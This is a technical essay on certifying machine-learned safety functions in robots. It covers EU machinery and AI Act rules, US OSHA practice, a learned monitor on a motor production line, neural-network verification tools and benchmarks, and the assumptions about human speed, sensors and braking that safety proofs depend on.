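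The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before delivery. This matters because developers train most robot networks and fix their weights before installing them. One reading is that such a network no longer evolves and so falls outside Part A. Recital 55 gives this reading some support, because it exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving".

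The same recital also describes the exempt software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which hardly fits a network trained on examples. Data dependency and opacity are as much a problem in a fixed network as in one that keeps learning. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that the category covers behaviour learned in training as well as learning during use. That is only one consultancy's opinion, but it fits the stated purpose better than the narrow reading. Until the European Commission or a court settles the matter, a careful maker would plan for independent assessment.

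The question could affect the humanoids designed to work without fences that companies plan to sell next year. Agility uses AI to detect people near Digit 5. If a protective stop depends on that detection, and if fixed networks count as self-evolving, Agility's own declaration won't be enough for a CE mark. A conventional sensor that triggered the stop by itself would avoid the issue.

A learned task policy generally doesn't fall under these entries, because its job is to move boxes, not to protect people. Its maker still has to include it in the risk assessment. Annex III of the regulation, which sets out the essential safety requirements, also prohibits the controls of self-evolving machinery from making it act outside its defined task and movement space. Neither rule requires an outside expert to examine the policy itself.

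### Machinery and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, originally applied to machinery alongside the machinery rules, so a learned safety component would have had to satisfy both. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B.

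Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents, and ensure "a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act. They must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

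Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards, so its failure could kill someone. The concern is fair until the replacement requirements exist, since their strength depends on what the Commission writes. But the omnibus didn't remove the independent assessment of learned safety components that the Machinery Regulation requires from January 2027. For up to 18 months after that, assessors may have to judge these components without the detailed AI requirements. Makers can meanwhile rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, once the EU has recognised any.

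The omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only where its intended purpose "is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety". The recitals exclude systems meant solely for automation, convenience or better performance, and most task policies fit that description. However, the definition still includes a component "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety of persons". This seems to cover a policy that can swing a steel bar into someone, unless an independent safety function prevents the swing. The case for treating a policy as an ordinary, uncertified program is therefore strongest when something else reliably prevents its mistakes from causing harm.

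### American practice

The United States has no equivalent list of robot components that need independent assessment before sale. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no regulation specifically for industrial robots. It mainly regulates employers, through general rules on guarding machines and on isolating them from power during maintenance.

When no specific rule covers a hazard, OSHA can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA must show, among other things, that the employer or the industry recognized the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. It can use a voluntary standard such as R15.06 to help show both.

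An American factory could therefore install a machine-learned person detector without getting federal approval for it, but the factory would bear the risk that an inspector, a court or an insurer later found the safeguard inadequate. Customers may still demand certification, and local rules may require a recognised laboratory to test electrical equipment, but the employer decides much more for itself than it would under the new EU rules.

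### A learned monitor on a motor line

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested one learned system for the task and another for safety on a working production line. Two robot arms picked up electric motors, inserted three cables into each and soldered them. They finished 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, with no fence between them and the workers who came and went with materials.

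The researchers kept a conventional program for the sequence of steps and used taught movements where those were good enough. Learned controllers handled the grasping, insertion and soldering. In 2 of 324 operations, the system wrongly registered a cable as fully inserted, and the cable came loose later. Each repair took about 47 seconds.

This is a good result for a task program, but it would be terrible for a safety function. Two failures in just over five hours is a rate of about 0.4 per hour, nearly 400,000 times the upper limit of level d. Because a loose cable endangers nobody, the task program can have an error rate that no one would tolerate in the stopping system.

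The safety monitor is the harder case. A laser sensor at the corner of the workstation records the surroundings as a point cloud, and a neural network predicts which parts of the space are occupied. A stop zone covers the area where the arms work, and a slow-down zone extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table. If the network marks more than 0.1% of the stop zone as occupied, the arms stop. If it does so only in the slow-down zone, they slow to 70% of their normal speed.

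A percentage threshold is unusual for a safety device. In a zone of 2 m³ (an assumed size), 0.1% is 2 litres, about five times the volume of a hand. The network marks small blocks of space, so a hand would count for more than its true volume, but it is unclear from the threshold alone whether one hand is enough to stop the arms. By contrast, the maker of a certified light curtain states the smallest object the curtain will detect, for instance a rod 14 mm thick, about the width of a finger.

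The slow-down zone is also too narrow to satisfy the distance rule by itself. A person moving at 1.6 m/s crosses 0.3 m in 0.19 seconds and 0.6 m in 0.38 seconds. With the values from the earlier worked example, even an arm moving at 0.25 m/s needs 0.70 m of separation. The arms would have to stay well back from the edge of the table, or contact with them would have to be harmless.

Kim and colleagues rely partly on contact being harmless. They used collaborative arms, which normally halt when they detect a collision, and they write that the slow-down brings the speed below conservative limits for power and force limiting. The arm's normal speed determines whether the safety claim depends on the network. If contact at that speed already stays within the force limits, a person the network misses is not hit too hard, and the monitor only adds a margin. If the arm has to slow down to meet the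 limits, a missed person is hit too hard, so the network is performing a safety function. Their wording suggests the second case, at least for some movements.

The soldering iron makes the ordinary collision stop even less adequate. One arm carries a hot, pointed tip, and a collision stop acts only after contact. The force limits assume a blunt surface and do not account for burns. Unless a guard covers the tip, something has to keep people away from it, and this cell relied on the learned monitor to do that.

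The researchers call the monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system, and leave certification to later work. They all work for Neuromeka, the robot maker whose factory hosted the test. Five hours without a reported injury is too little evidence to tell a monitor at level d from one that is thousands of times worse.

One way to certify such a cell would be to back up the network with an ordinary safety scanner. The scanner, the safety controller and the brakes would have to meet the distance rule by themselves, at level d, even if the network detected nobody. The network could then slow the arms early and smoothly, so that the scanner rarely had to stop them. If the network missed somebody, the scanner would stop the arms and the factory would lose a few seconds of production.

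This would give up part of the benefit the researchers wanted from a learned monitor, which they used to tighten the zones so that the arms could keep working while people stood close by. A scanner that has to guarantee the distance by itself needs a larger field, and it would stop the arms in some situations that the network could correctly classify as safe. To keep the tight zones, the company would have to show that the network itself detects people reliably enough across all the images or point clouds it might receive.

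## Proving that a neural network obeys the rule

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed calculation, so a program called a verifier can work out what the network does over a whole range of inputs without trying them one at a time. Verifiers can prove that a small network stays within a limit for every input in that range, but the models that control the newest robots are far too large for them.

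### The verifier's question

A verifier looks for a counterexample. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, give the question in its usual form:

∃x: P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

Here N is the network, P describes the allowed inputs and Q describes a breach of the specification. The verifier checks whether any allowed input makes the network's output breach the specification. If it finds one, the engineer can study that failure. If it proves that there is none, the network obeys the specification on every allowed input, including those nobody thought to test.

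Suppose a network receives the distance d to the nearest person and outputs the robot's speed towards them. For the distance rule, P says that d lies between 0 and 3 m, and Q says that the commanded speed exceeds the speed limit. With the values from the earlier worked example, the limit in metres per second is:

v_max(d) = √(5d + 1.45) − 1.975

Below 0.49 m the formula gives a negative number, and the robot has to stand still.

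### A proof by hand

Many neural networks consist of simple units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. It is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second. A toy network with two of them might calculate the speed like this:

N(d) = ReLU(d − 0.5) − ReLU(d − 1.5)

The first unit switches on at 0.5 m and the second at 1.5 m, so the network's output is a different straight line in each of three ranges:

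| Distance | First unit | Second unit | Commanded speed | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 m | off | off | 0 | 0, rising to 0.01 m/s |
| 0.5 to 1.5 m | on | off | d − 0.5, from 0 to 1 m/s | 0.01 to 1.02 m/s |
| 1.5 to 3 m | on | on | 1 m/s | 1.02 to 2.08 m/s |

In the first range the robot stands still, which the rule always allows. In the last, the command stays at 1 m/s and the limit never falls below 1.02 m/s. In the middle range, the command rises in a straight line from zero at 0.5 m to 1 m/s at 1.5 m, while the limit rises from 0.01 m/s to 1.02 m/s. The graph of the limit bends like an arch, so since it lies above the command's line at both ends of the range, it also lies above it everywhere in between. The network therefore obeys the limit at every distance from 0 to 3 m.

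The network satisfies the rule by only a small margin. If the integrator raises the allowance from 0.25 m to 0.27 m, the robot has to stand still until the person is 0.51 m away. At 0.505 m the network still commands 0.005 m/s, so a verifier would return that distance as a counterexample. Somebody would then have to retrain the network or change its numbers, and repeat the proof.

### Why larger networks are harder

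Two units have four on-off patterns, but one is impossible here because no distance is both below 0.5 m and above 1.5 m. Each additional unit can double the number of patterns, so a network with 64 units has up to 2⁶⁴, about 18 quintillion. A computer that checked a billion per second would need 585 years to check them all.

That is an upper limit, and the true number also depends on how many inputs the network has. If the only input to a single layer of 64 units is one distance, the units divide its range into at most 65 pieces. With 11 inputs, the maximum is about 930 billion. Adding sensor readings can therefore make a proof much harder, even if the network gains no units.

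Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Finding one, or proving that none exists, can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case.

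The difficulty arises because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. In the problem known as 3-SAT, the solver has to make a list of conditions true at the same time, each with three alternatives, such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can represent this condition:

1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

The result is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Extra units can reject values between 0 and 1. A verifier that could quickly answer every question about such networks could also quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, and nobody knows how to do that.

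However, NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks, so the network in a particular robot may not be hard to verify. With unlimited time, a verifier could check any ReLU network against linear limits, because the network has a finite number of activation patterns. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test with 100 logic puzzles of up to 100 variables each, encoded as networks. Four tools solved all of them.

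The Reluplex algorithm already took advantage of this gap between the worst case and ordinary cases by splitting a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only when it had to. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that often no split is needed. Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its 45 networks have 300 units and five inputs each. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. Faster computers and better algorithms both contributed to the improvement.

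### Bounds and branches

A verifier can rule out many patterns at once by calculating bounds on the output. The crudest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. When d is between 0 and 3 m, the first unit of the toy network outputs between 0 and 2.5, and the second between 0 and 1.5, so the upper bound on their difference is 2.5 m/s.

The bound of 2.5 m/s is correct, but it can't prove that the network obeys the rule because it is over the limit even at 3 m. The network never commands more than 1 m/s. The bound is too high because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, which allows the first to output 2.5 while the second outputs 0. Both units depend on the same distance, and the first outputs 2.5 only when the person is 3 m away, where the second outputs 1.5.

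A better method encloses each unit between straight lines that still depend on d. Over the whole range, the first unit never exceeds 5d/6. The second never falls below α(d − 1.5), for any slope α between 0 and 1. The commanded speed is therefore at most:

5d/6 − α(d − 1.5)

If α is 5/6, the terms with d cancel and the bound drops to 1.25 m/s, which is half the crude bound and takes almost no extra work to compute.

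Even 1.25 m/s is too fast when the person is close, so the verifier splits the problem, using a procedure called branch-and-bound. It calculates new bounds separately for the case where the first unit is off and the case where it is on. It drops every case that is now provably safe and splits the others again. For the toy network, two splits reproduce the three ranges in the table. In a larger network, one good bound can eliminate a branch that contains billions of patterns.

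α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines branch-and-bound with straight-line bounds of this kind. It adjusts slopes like α automatically and runs many calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools used the same combination the year before.

### What verifiers can handle

The main track of the competition had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The size of the networks varied enormously, and so did the range of inputs that each proof had to cover:

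| Network | Parameters (learned numbers) | Inputs covered by one problem |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within fixed bounds, for 2 to 6 variables |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | A range for each of five flight variables |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One image, with tiny changes to its pixels |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | One image, with changes to between one and all of its pixel values |

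The vision-language-action model OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026). That is about 50 times as many as VGG-16 and well over a million times as many as the largest of the networks that verification tools checked over their whole range of states. OpenVLA dates from 2024, and some newer models are smaller. The paper lists certified robustness over a robot's whole trajectory as an open problem.

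α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the VGG-16 properties, but each one covered only small changes to a single photograph. When the inputs vary so little, most units stay on or stay off throughout, so the verifier doesn't have to split them into on and off cases. The difficulty of a proof depends more on how many units can switch than on how many the network has. One set of problems in the competition uses networks rewritten so that more units can switch. These networks compute exactly the same outputs as the originals, but their properties are harder to prove.

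A robot needs proofs that cover far more than one photograph. In another test, the tools had to prove that a network would still recognise an indoor object after the camera moved slightly. The leading tools solved 99 of 100 problems, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a robot's camera moves whenever a motor vibrates.

Engineers can cover more images by describing them indirectly. One benchmark uses a generator, a network that takes five numbers and draws a picture of a car at a chosen distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks ranges of those five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The two leading tools solved 20 of the benchmark's 21 problems, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. This approach would suit the distance rule well, but the proof covers only images that the generator can draw, which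 are at most 64 by 64 pixels. Nobody has shown that a generator can draw everything a factory camera might record.

Spoken or written instructions add another set of inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words and word fragments) could receive about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token instructions. A verifier can't check them one by one, so it needs a compact description of the instructions the robot might receive.

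Vision-language-action models also use transformers, whose outputs are harder to bound than those of a plain ReLU network. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark excluded most images with known counterexamples, so it can't show whether ACT's 77 additional proofs are correct. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other problems.

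A verifier is itself a complicated program and can make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak wrote Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with an AI coding assistant. It had no incorrect results, but one competition doesn't show that its code is free of faults.

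Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the robot's computer rounds after every step, and two computers may round differently. The organisers gave full points for counterexamples whose outputs missed the limit by up to 0.0001, because rounding alone can cause errors of that size. For the toy network, a margin of 0.01 m/s is ample protection. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, so an assessor would have to trust only the checker.

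### When the output changes the next input

So far the network has received one input and produced one output. In a working robot, the output moves the robot, the movement changes what the sensors measure, and the network receives the new measurement a fraction of a second later.

The distance rule largely avoids this complication. Its formula already accounts for everything that might happen until the robot stops, so the verifier only has to check the speed at the current distance, provided that a protective stop takes over if the gap becomes too small. Many other requirements have no such formula. To prove that a humanoid will not fall over, for example, the verifier has to follow the robot's movements through many successive decisions.

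To prove that a neural network obeys the rule, verifiers usually calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in after a given time. They can rarely calculate it exactly, so they use an over-approximation, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it. If this larger set includes no unsafe state, neither does the reachable set. But each step starts from the over-approximation calculated in the previous step, so the errors accumulate.

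The toy network shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the person stands still at a distance of between 1.00 and 1.01 m, and the robot updates its speed every 0.1 seconds. In the middle range, the distance after each step is:

d − 0.1(d − 0.5) = 0.9d + 0.05

The uncertainty therefore shrinks by 10% per step, and after two seconds the 10 mm range has narrowed to 1.2 mm. If interval arithmetic treats the distance and the speed as independent, it combines the greatest distance with the lowest speed and the smallest distance with the highest speed, so the range grows by 10% per step. After two seconds it is 67 mm wide, 55 times the true width. Every step of the calculation is correct, but the range soon becomes too wide to prove anything.

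Better tools track how the speed depends on the distance, using straight lines or more complex curves. They also divide the starting states into smaller groups and follow each group separately. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of such tools. The 2026 comparison covered four tools and 12 test systems.

One of these systems has its own version of the distance rule, which requires a car to stay at least 10 + 1.4v metres behind the car in front, where v is its own speed in metres per second, for five seconds after the front car starts to brake. The network has five layers of 20 units and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. If a verifier wrote out all 50 decisions over the five seconds as one calculation, it would have to handle 5,000 units instead of 100. Sasaki and colleagues say that most research still examines networks in isolation,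 and that verifying them as part of a moving system remains a key challenge.

### Proofs with no time limit

A proof that a robot stays safe for five seconds does not show that it stays safe after that. Some robots are hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a foot touching the floor or a gripper closing. Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that no algorithm can determine, for every hybrid system, whether it will ever reach an unsafe state.

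The proof works because a hybrid system can imitate a computer. For instance, it might store a counter in one variable by halving the variable each time the counter goes up. Deciding whether the system reaches a certain state is then equivalent to deciding whether a computer program will ever finish, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

This property, called undecidability, is a stronger obstacle than NP-completeness because unlimited computing time doesn't remove it. Like NP-completeness, though, it applies to methods that must work for every system. The imitation also needs variables of unlimited precision, which no real robot has. Engineers can still prove that a particular robot is safe, and a verifier that can't find a proof can return "unknown".

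One way to prove safety for all time is to find a region of states that contains no unsafe state and that the robot never leaves once inside. Errors then don't accumulate, because the proof has to cover only one step from each state in the region.

Finding such a region is the hard part. A very general method divides the possible states into a grid and works out for each cell whether the robot can still avoid harm. An arm with six joints has 12 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. With 100 cells per variable, the grid has 10²⁴ cells, and storing one byte for each would take a trillion terabytes. Adding a person's position and velocity on the floor would multiply the storage by 100 million.

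A neural network can replace the grid. Engineers train it to mark the safe region, and a verifier then checks the two properties for every state. The safety certificates in the table above work this way. The competition had 12 of them, and three tools settled every one, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. But these certificates covered at most six state variables, half as many as the arm has.

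Such a proof also depends on equations that describe how the robot moves. A related benchmark, on the stability of a small drone, replaces the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them. The tools' proofs are valid for that approximation, so someone still has to show how closely the real drone follows it.

### A small network after the large one

Corsi and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, published FEARL in June 2026. It passes the large model's output through a small network and verifies only the small network.

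The large model receives the camera image and the instruction, and outputs between 12 and 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small network receives these numbers together with simple safety readings, such as the robot's position or the distances measured by 11 laser beams, and selects the robot's next action. The small network has two layers of 32 units.

The safety properties refer only to the safety readings. For example, if the first three laser beams on the left all measure 0.2 m or less, the robot must not turn left or drive forward. The verifier checks each property for every combination of numbers that the large model could output, so a proof holds even if the large model misreads the image.

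The small networks don't obey these properties everywhere, so a yes-or-no check of the whole input range would fail. The researchers instead used a tool called ε-ProVe to find the parts of the range where a network does obey them. When the robot runs, a separate program called a shield, which replaces unsafe actions, has to monitor only the rest of the range.

The team tested the system in simulation. They ran 100 attempts per policy and averaged the results over three random seeds:

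| Task | Certified volume | Verification time | Success without / with shield | Violations without / with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-dimensional arena | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% | 1.13% |
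| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% | 0.74% |

The shield prevented every violation, and in three of the tasks it reduced performance only slightly. The exception was SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model with about 256 million parameters, whose success rate fell by 11.9 percentage points even though the shield replaced only about one action in 90. Replacing a single action at the wrong moment may be enough to make an attempt fail.

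The researchers then moved a version of the indoor policy, without retraining it, to a real Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a 2.5 by 1.8 m area. In 18 attempts with the shield, the robot reached its goal 11 times and never collided with anything. Without the shield, it also reached its goal 11 times out of 18, but it collided in five attempts. The shield intervened in 7.8% of steps, far more often than in simulation. The results are encouraging, but 18 attempts are too few to establish a low collision rate.

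### What the FEARL certificate covers

The certificate is statistical, because ε-ProVe tests random points instead of calculating strict bounds. In the simulated tasks, the target was 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. For the real robot, the team cut the number of points from 3,500 to 100 to keep the calculation manageable, and reported 97.6% confidence. But if 0.5% of a region is unsafe, 100 random points will all miss the unsafe part 61% of the time, so the 97.6% figure must rest on more than one set of 100 points.

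A tolerance of 0.5% is also very large by the standards of machine safety. Corsi and colleagues derive an upper bound on the rate of violations, which would allow 0.4% of the indoor robot's decisions to be unsafe if it visited every part of the input range equally often. At four decisions per second, that is up to 57 unsafe decisions an hour, whereas a safety function at performance level d may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours. The simulated robots did much better than the bound, but the certificate guarantees nothing stronger.

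The guarantee is weaker still because real robots don't visit every situation equally often. The certificate measures volume, and a robot may spend most of its time in a small part of that volume. If the indoor robot stayed within a thousandth of the range, the bound on its violations would exceed 100% and so provide no guarantee.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Taken literally, each indoor property applies only when two or three neighbouring beams all measure 0.2 m or less, which is about 1% of the possible readings by volume. The other 99% would be safe by default, so the certified volume should be at least about 99%, not 78.9%. The percentages probably refer only to the readings to which a property applies. If so, the robot is close to an obstacle in all of the 21.1% without a certificate.

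The same wording would not cover some thin obstacles. The standard for driverless trucks uses an upright cylinder 70 mm thick as a test piece to represent a leg. The beams are 18 degrees apart, so from 0.2 m away the cylinder blocks at most one of them. None of the five properties would then forbid the robot from driving forward.

For properties this simple, the robot could also check every action as it runs, without a certificate. That would be safer than switching the shield off in regions that may contain undetected violations. Corsi and colleagues argue that such checks become slow when a robot has many constraints and a continuous range of actions, and that a certificate shows before deployment how much the policy will depend on its shield. The second argument is persuasive even for simple properties, because engineers can then improve the policy before the robot shares space with people.

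An exact verifier could remove the statistical uncertainty by rechecking each certified region. This seems a practical next step because the small network, with 64 units, is well within the size that the competition tools handle. Some checks would be slow, though, because the network has 23 to 131 inputs, depending on the task.

A more basic limit is that these properties keep the robot from driving into stationary objects, but none of them is the distance rule. The indoor robot moves at 0.25 m/s, and with the values from the worked example, an arm at that speed must stay 0.70 m from a person. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers FEARL's 0.2 m in an eighth of a second, half the time between two of the robot's decisions. The researchers could use the same design with a stricter property, such as the toy example's speed limit, and then repeat the training and verification.

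Some requirements don't fit the design because range and position readings can't express them. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass cup near the edge of a table. A rule that depends on whether the gripper holds a sponge or a knife has the same problem. Only the large model receives the image that shows the difference, and the certificate deliberately doesn't rely on any assumption about that model's output.

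## What every proof assumes about people, sensors and surroundings

The proof for the toy network assumed that the distance d was correct. In a real robot cell, a sensor has to measure that distance accurately, people have to walk no faster than the speed assumed in the speed limit, and the arm has to brake as hard as its model predicts. A proof shows only that the robot obeys the rule if these assumptions are true.

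If the proof itself contains no mistakes, the robot can break the rule only when at least one assumption is false. The probability of a breach is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each assumption fails:

P(breach) ≤ P(A₁ is false) + P(A₂ is false) + … + P(Aₙ is false)

If a proof relies on a model in which nobody runs, but someone runs near the robot once every thousand hours, the proof can't rule out a safety breach that often. Breaches may be much rarer, since most runners won't head for the robot's arm, but the proof gives no reason to expect that.

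### How people move

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* assumes that no part of a person's body approaches the robot at more than 1.6 m/s, the walking speed from ISO 13855. Under this assumption, a hand must be within 1.6t metres of where it started after t seconds, whatever the person intends. But ISO 13855 uses 2.0 m/s for a moving hand, and someone who reaches forward while walking can move a hand even faster.

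Now suppose the person runs at 3 m/s, a jogging pace. An arm moving at 1 m/s needed 1.48 m of separation in the earlier worked example. With the higher speed, the same formula gives:

S = 0.15 + 3 × (0.15 + 0.4) + 0.20 + 0.25 = 2.25 m

A controller that still assumes people approach at 1.6 m/s lets the runner come 0.77 m too close before it triggers the stop. The runner reaches the arm about 0.39 seconds later, while the arm is still moving at about 0.4 m/s. To protect the runner with a stop triggered at 1.48 m, the controller would have to limit the arm to 0.54 m/s.

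A higher assumed human speed protects more people but makes the robot less useful. The fastest sprinters reach about 12 m/s. A formula that assumed this speed would cover practically everyone, but the arm would need 7.2 m of clear space, which few factories could spare. Engineers therefore choose a speed that people near the robot rarely exceed.

People can also exceed 1.6 m/s by accident. The rigid-rod model used earlier for a falling humanoid gives a rough speed for a person who trips. As a rod of length L topples, the horizontal speed of its top end peaks at (2/3)√(gL), which is 2.7 m/s for someone 1.7 m tall. A real person bends and puts out their hands, but someone who trips over a cable could still plausibly move faster than the assumed 1.6 m/s.

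A program needs body measurements to determine whether the gap between a robot and a table could trap someone's arm. The framework takes them from a German standard, DIN 33402-2, and uses the 95th percentile as the upper limit, so about one person in 20 exceeds any given measurement. The researchers assume that somebody tells the system when a particularly large person works next to the robot. If nobody does, the program may classify a gap as too wide to trap that person's arm and allow a harder contact than a trapped arm can bear.

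Like most methods for limiting force, the framework also assumes that people don't actively move into a painful contact. Mathematically, this means the person and the robot never approach each other faster than the robot's own speed, so the assumption also rules out many unintentional movements toward the robot.

Excluding collisions that people cause by walking into the robot is defensible, because people can also hurt themselves on a parked trolley and a robot's controller can't stop them from walking into things. But backing into a robot arm while carrying a box is an ordinary accident, and a proof about contact energy that relies on this exclusion doesn't cover it.

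### Detecting a person

The framework assumes that a sensor measures the person's position with a known maximum error and a known maximum delay. Both are easy to allow for by increasing the required distance. Each centimetre of error adds a centimetre, and each tenth of a second of delay adds 0.26 m when an arm moving at 1 m/s and a person walking at 1.6 m/s approach each other. The researchers used a motion-tracking system in their experiments and say that laser scanners or depth cameras would also work.

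No allowance for measurement error can make up for a person the sensor fails to detect. The program calculates no possible positions for that person, finds no conflict and lets the arm run at full speed. A proof that assumes limited measurement error therefore also makes the much stronger assumption that the sensor detects everyone.

An engineer can define "something is closer than 1.5 m" exactly for a laser scanner, as any reading below 1.5 m, but nobody has a formula for which combinations of pixel values in a camera image show a person. A rule based on skin colour fails when someone wears gloves and a mask, and a rule that looks for a head above a pair of shoulders fails when someone bends down. Developers therefore rely on examples labelled by people, who can disagree about borderline cases such as the tip of a boot behind a pallet or a reflection in a steel door.

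Better labels can't settle every case, because one image doesn't always determine whether a person is present. A coat on a hook and the back of a crouching worker in the same coat might produce identical images. A program that receives only that image has to give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. A second camera or the preceding few seconds of video might distinguish them, but the specification would then have to cover that data too.

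Engineers can avoid relying on a sensor to tell people from objects by making the robot stop unless the sensor shows that the space is empty. A coat on a hook would then stop the robot, which delays its work but doesn't endanger anyone. Safety laser scanners work roughly this way, responding to any object in their field. The proof must still assume that a leg of a certain thickness reflects enough light for the scanner to register it, but this is a physical assumption, which a manufacturer can test with dark fabrics at different distances.

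Errors could enter through the camera system in the Fraunhofer study of protective fields. Bajrami and colleagues used a published neural network to find 18 points on the body, without retraining it on factory images. Where the depth camera gave no valid distance, which can happen at edges and on shiny surfaces, the software took a value from nearby pixels. At the edge of a hand, that value may be the distance to the wall behind the hand. The software also smoothed the positions over time to remove jitter.

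These choices are reasonable for mapping where people usually stand, and the researchers kept the camera out of the safety system. If a protective stop relied on the same choices, the system could judge a hand to be a metre farther away than it is or register its movement slightly late. Bajrami and colleagues add that researchers have given little attention to recognising human activity reliably among the obstructions of a real factory.

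A safety function needs a very low miss rate. Suppose people approach a robot ten times an hour and every missed approach counts as a dangerous failure. At the weak end of performance level d, which allows one dangerous failure in a million hours, the detector can miss at most one approach in ten million.

A camera that takes 30 images a second has several chances to detect each person, but a network's mistakes are systematic, so five images may be little better than one. If the network missed a person in 1% of images at random, it would miss them in five consecutive images only once in ten billion times. Because the mistakes are not random, the average miss rate per image is a poor measure of safety. An assessor would need the miss rate per approach, with separate figures for people who are crouching, partly hidden, unusually dressed or in poor light.

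### Obstacles, tools, loads and floors

To calculate where the robot could trap someone, the framework needs a description of every wall, table and other object that a person could be pressed against, and it treats these objects as fixed. The researchers say that factories usually have this information or can obtain it with a laser scan. If somebody later parks a trolley beside the arm, the trolley is missing from the description, so the framework treats a hand in front of it as free to swing away. The energy limits let the arm hit a free hand at roughly three to six times the speed allowed for a trapped one, so the arm could hit the trapped hand at several times the permitted speed.

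The tool and the load change how the robot moves. Suppose an arm's gripper is 1.3 m from the axis it turns around and moves at 1 m/s. If it picks up a 0.3 m rod that points outwards, the rod's tip moves at 1.23 m/s and needs 1.56 m of separation from a person. A controller that measures distance from the gripper would therefore have to keep the gripper 1.86 m away. A heavy load can also weaken the braking.

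The following table gives the distance needed at 1 m/s when one assumption in the worked example is false:

| False assumption | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.48 m |
| The person runs at 3 m/s | 2.25 m |
| The system reacts 0.1 seconds later | 1.74 m |
| A load reduces braking from 2.5 to 2 m/s² | 1.69 m |
| The arm holds an unmodelled 0.3 m rod | 1.86 m from the gripper |
| The sensor misses the person | No distance is enough |

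Errors also compound. The arm needs 3.00 m of separation if the person runs, the system reacts late and the load weakens the braking. The combined increase is larger than the sum of the three separate increases because the runner covers extra ground during the longer stopping time.

A mobile robot's braking distance depends on the floor as well as the brakes. Tyres can't slow a truck faster than μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and floor. The example truck brakes at 1 m/s², which requires a coefficient of at least 0.10 even if every wheel brakes. If spilled oil lowers the coefficient to 0.05, the braking distance from 2 m/s grows from 2.0 m to 4.1 m, and the truck can't stop within its 2.8 m detection field.

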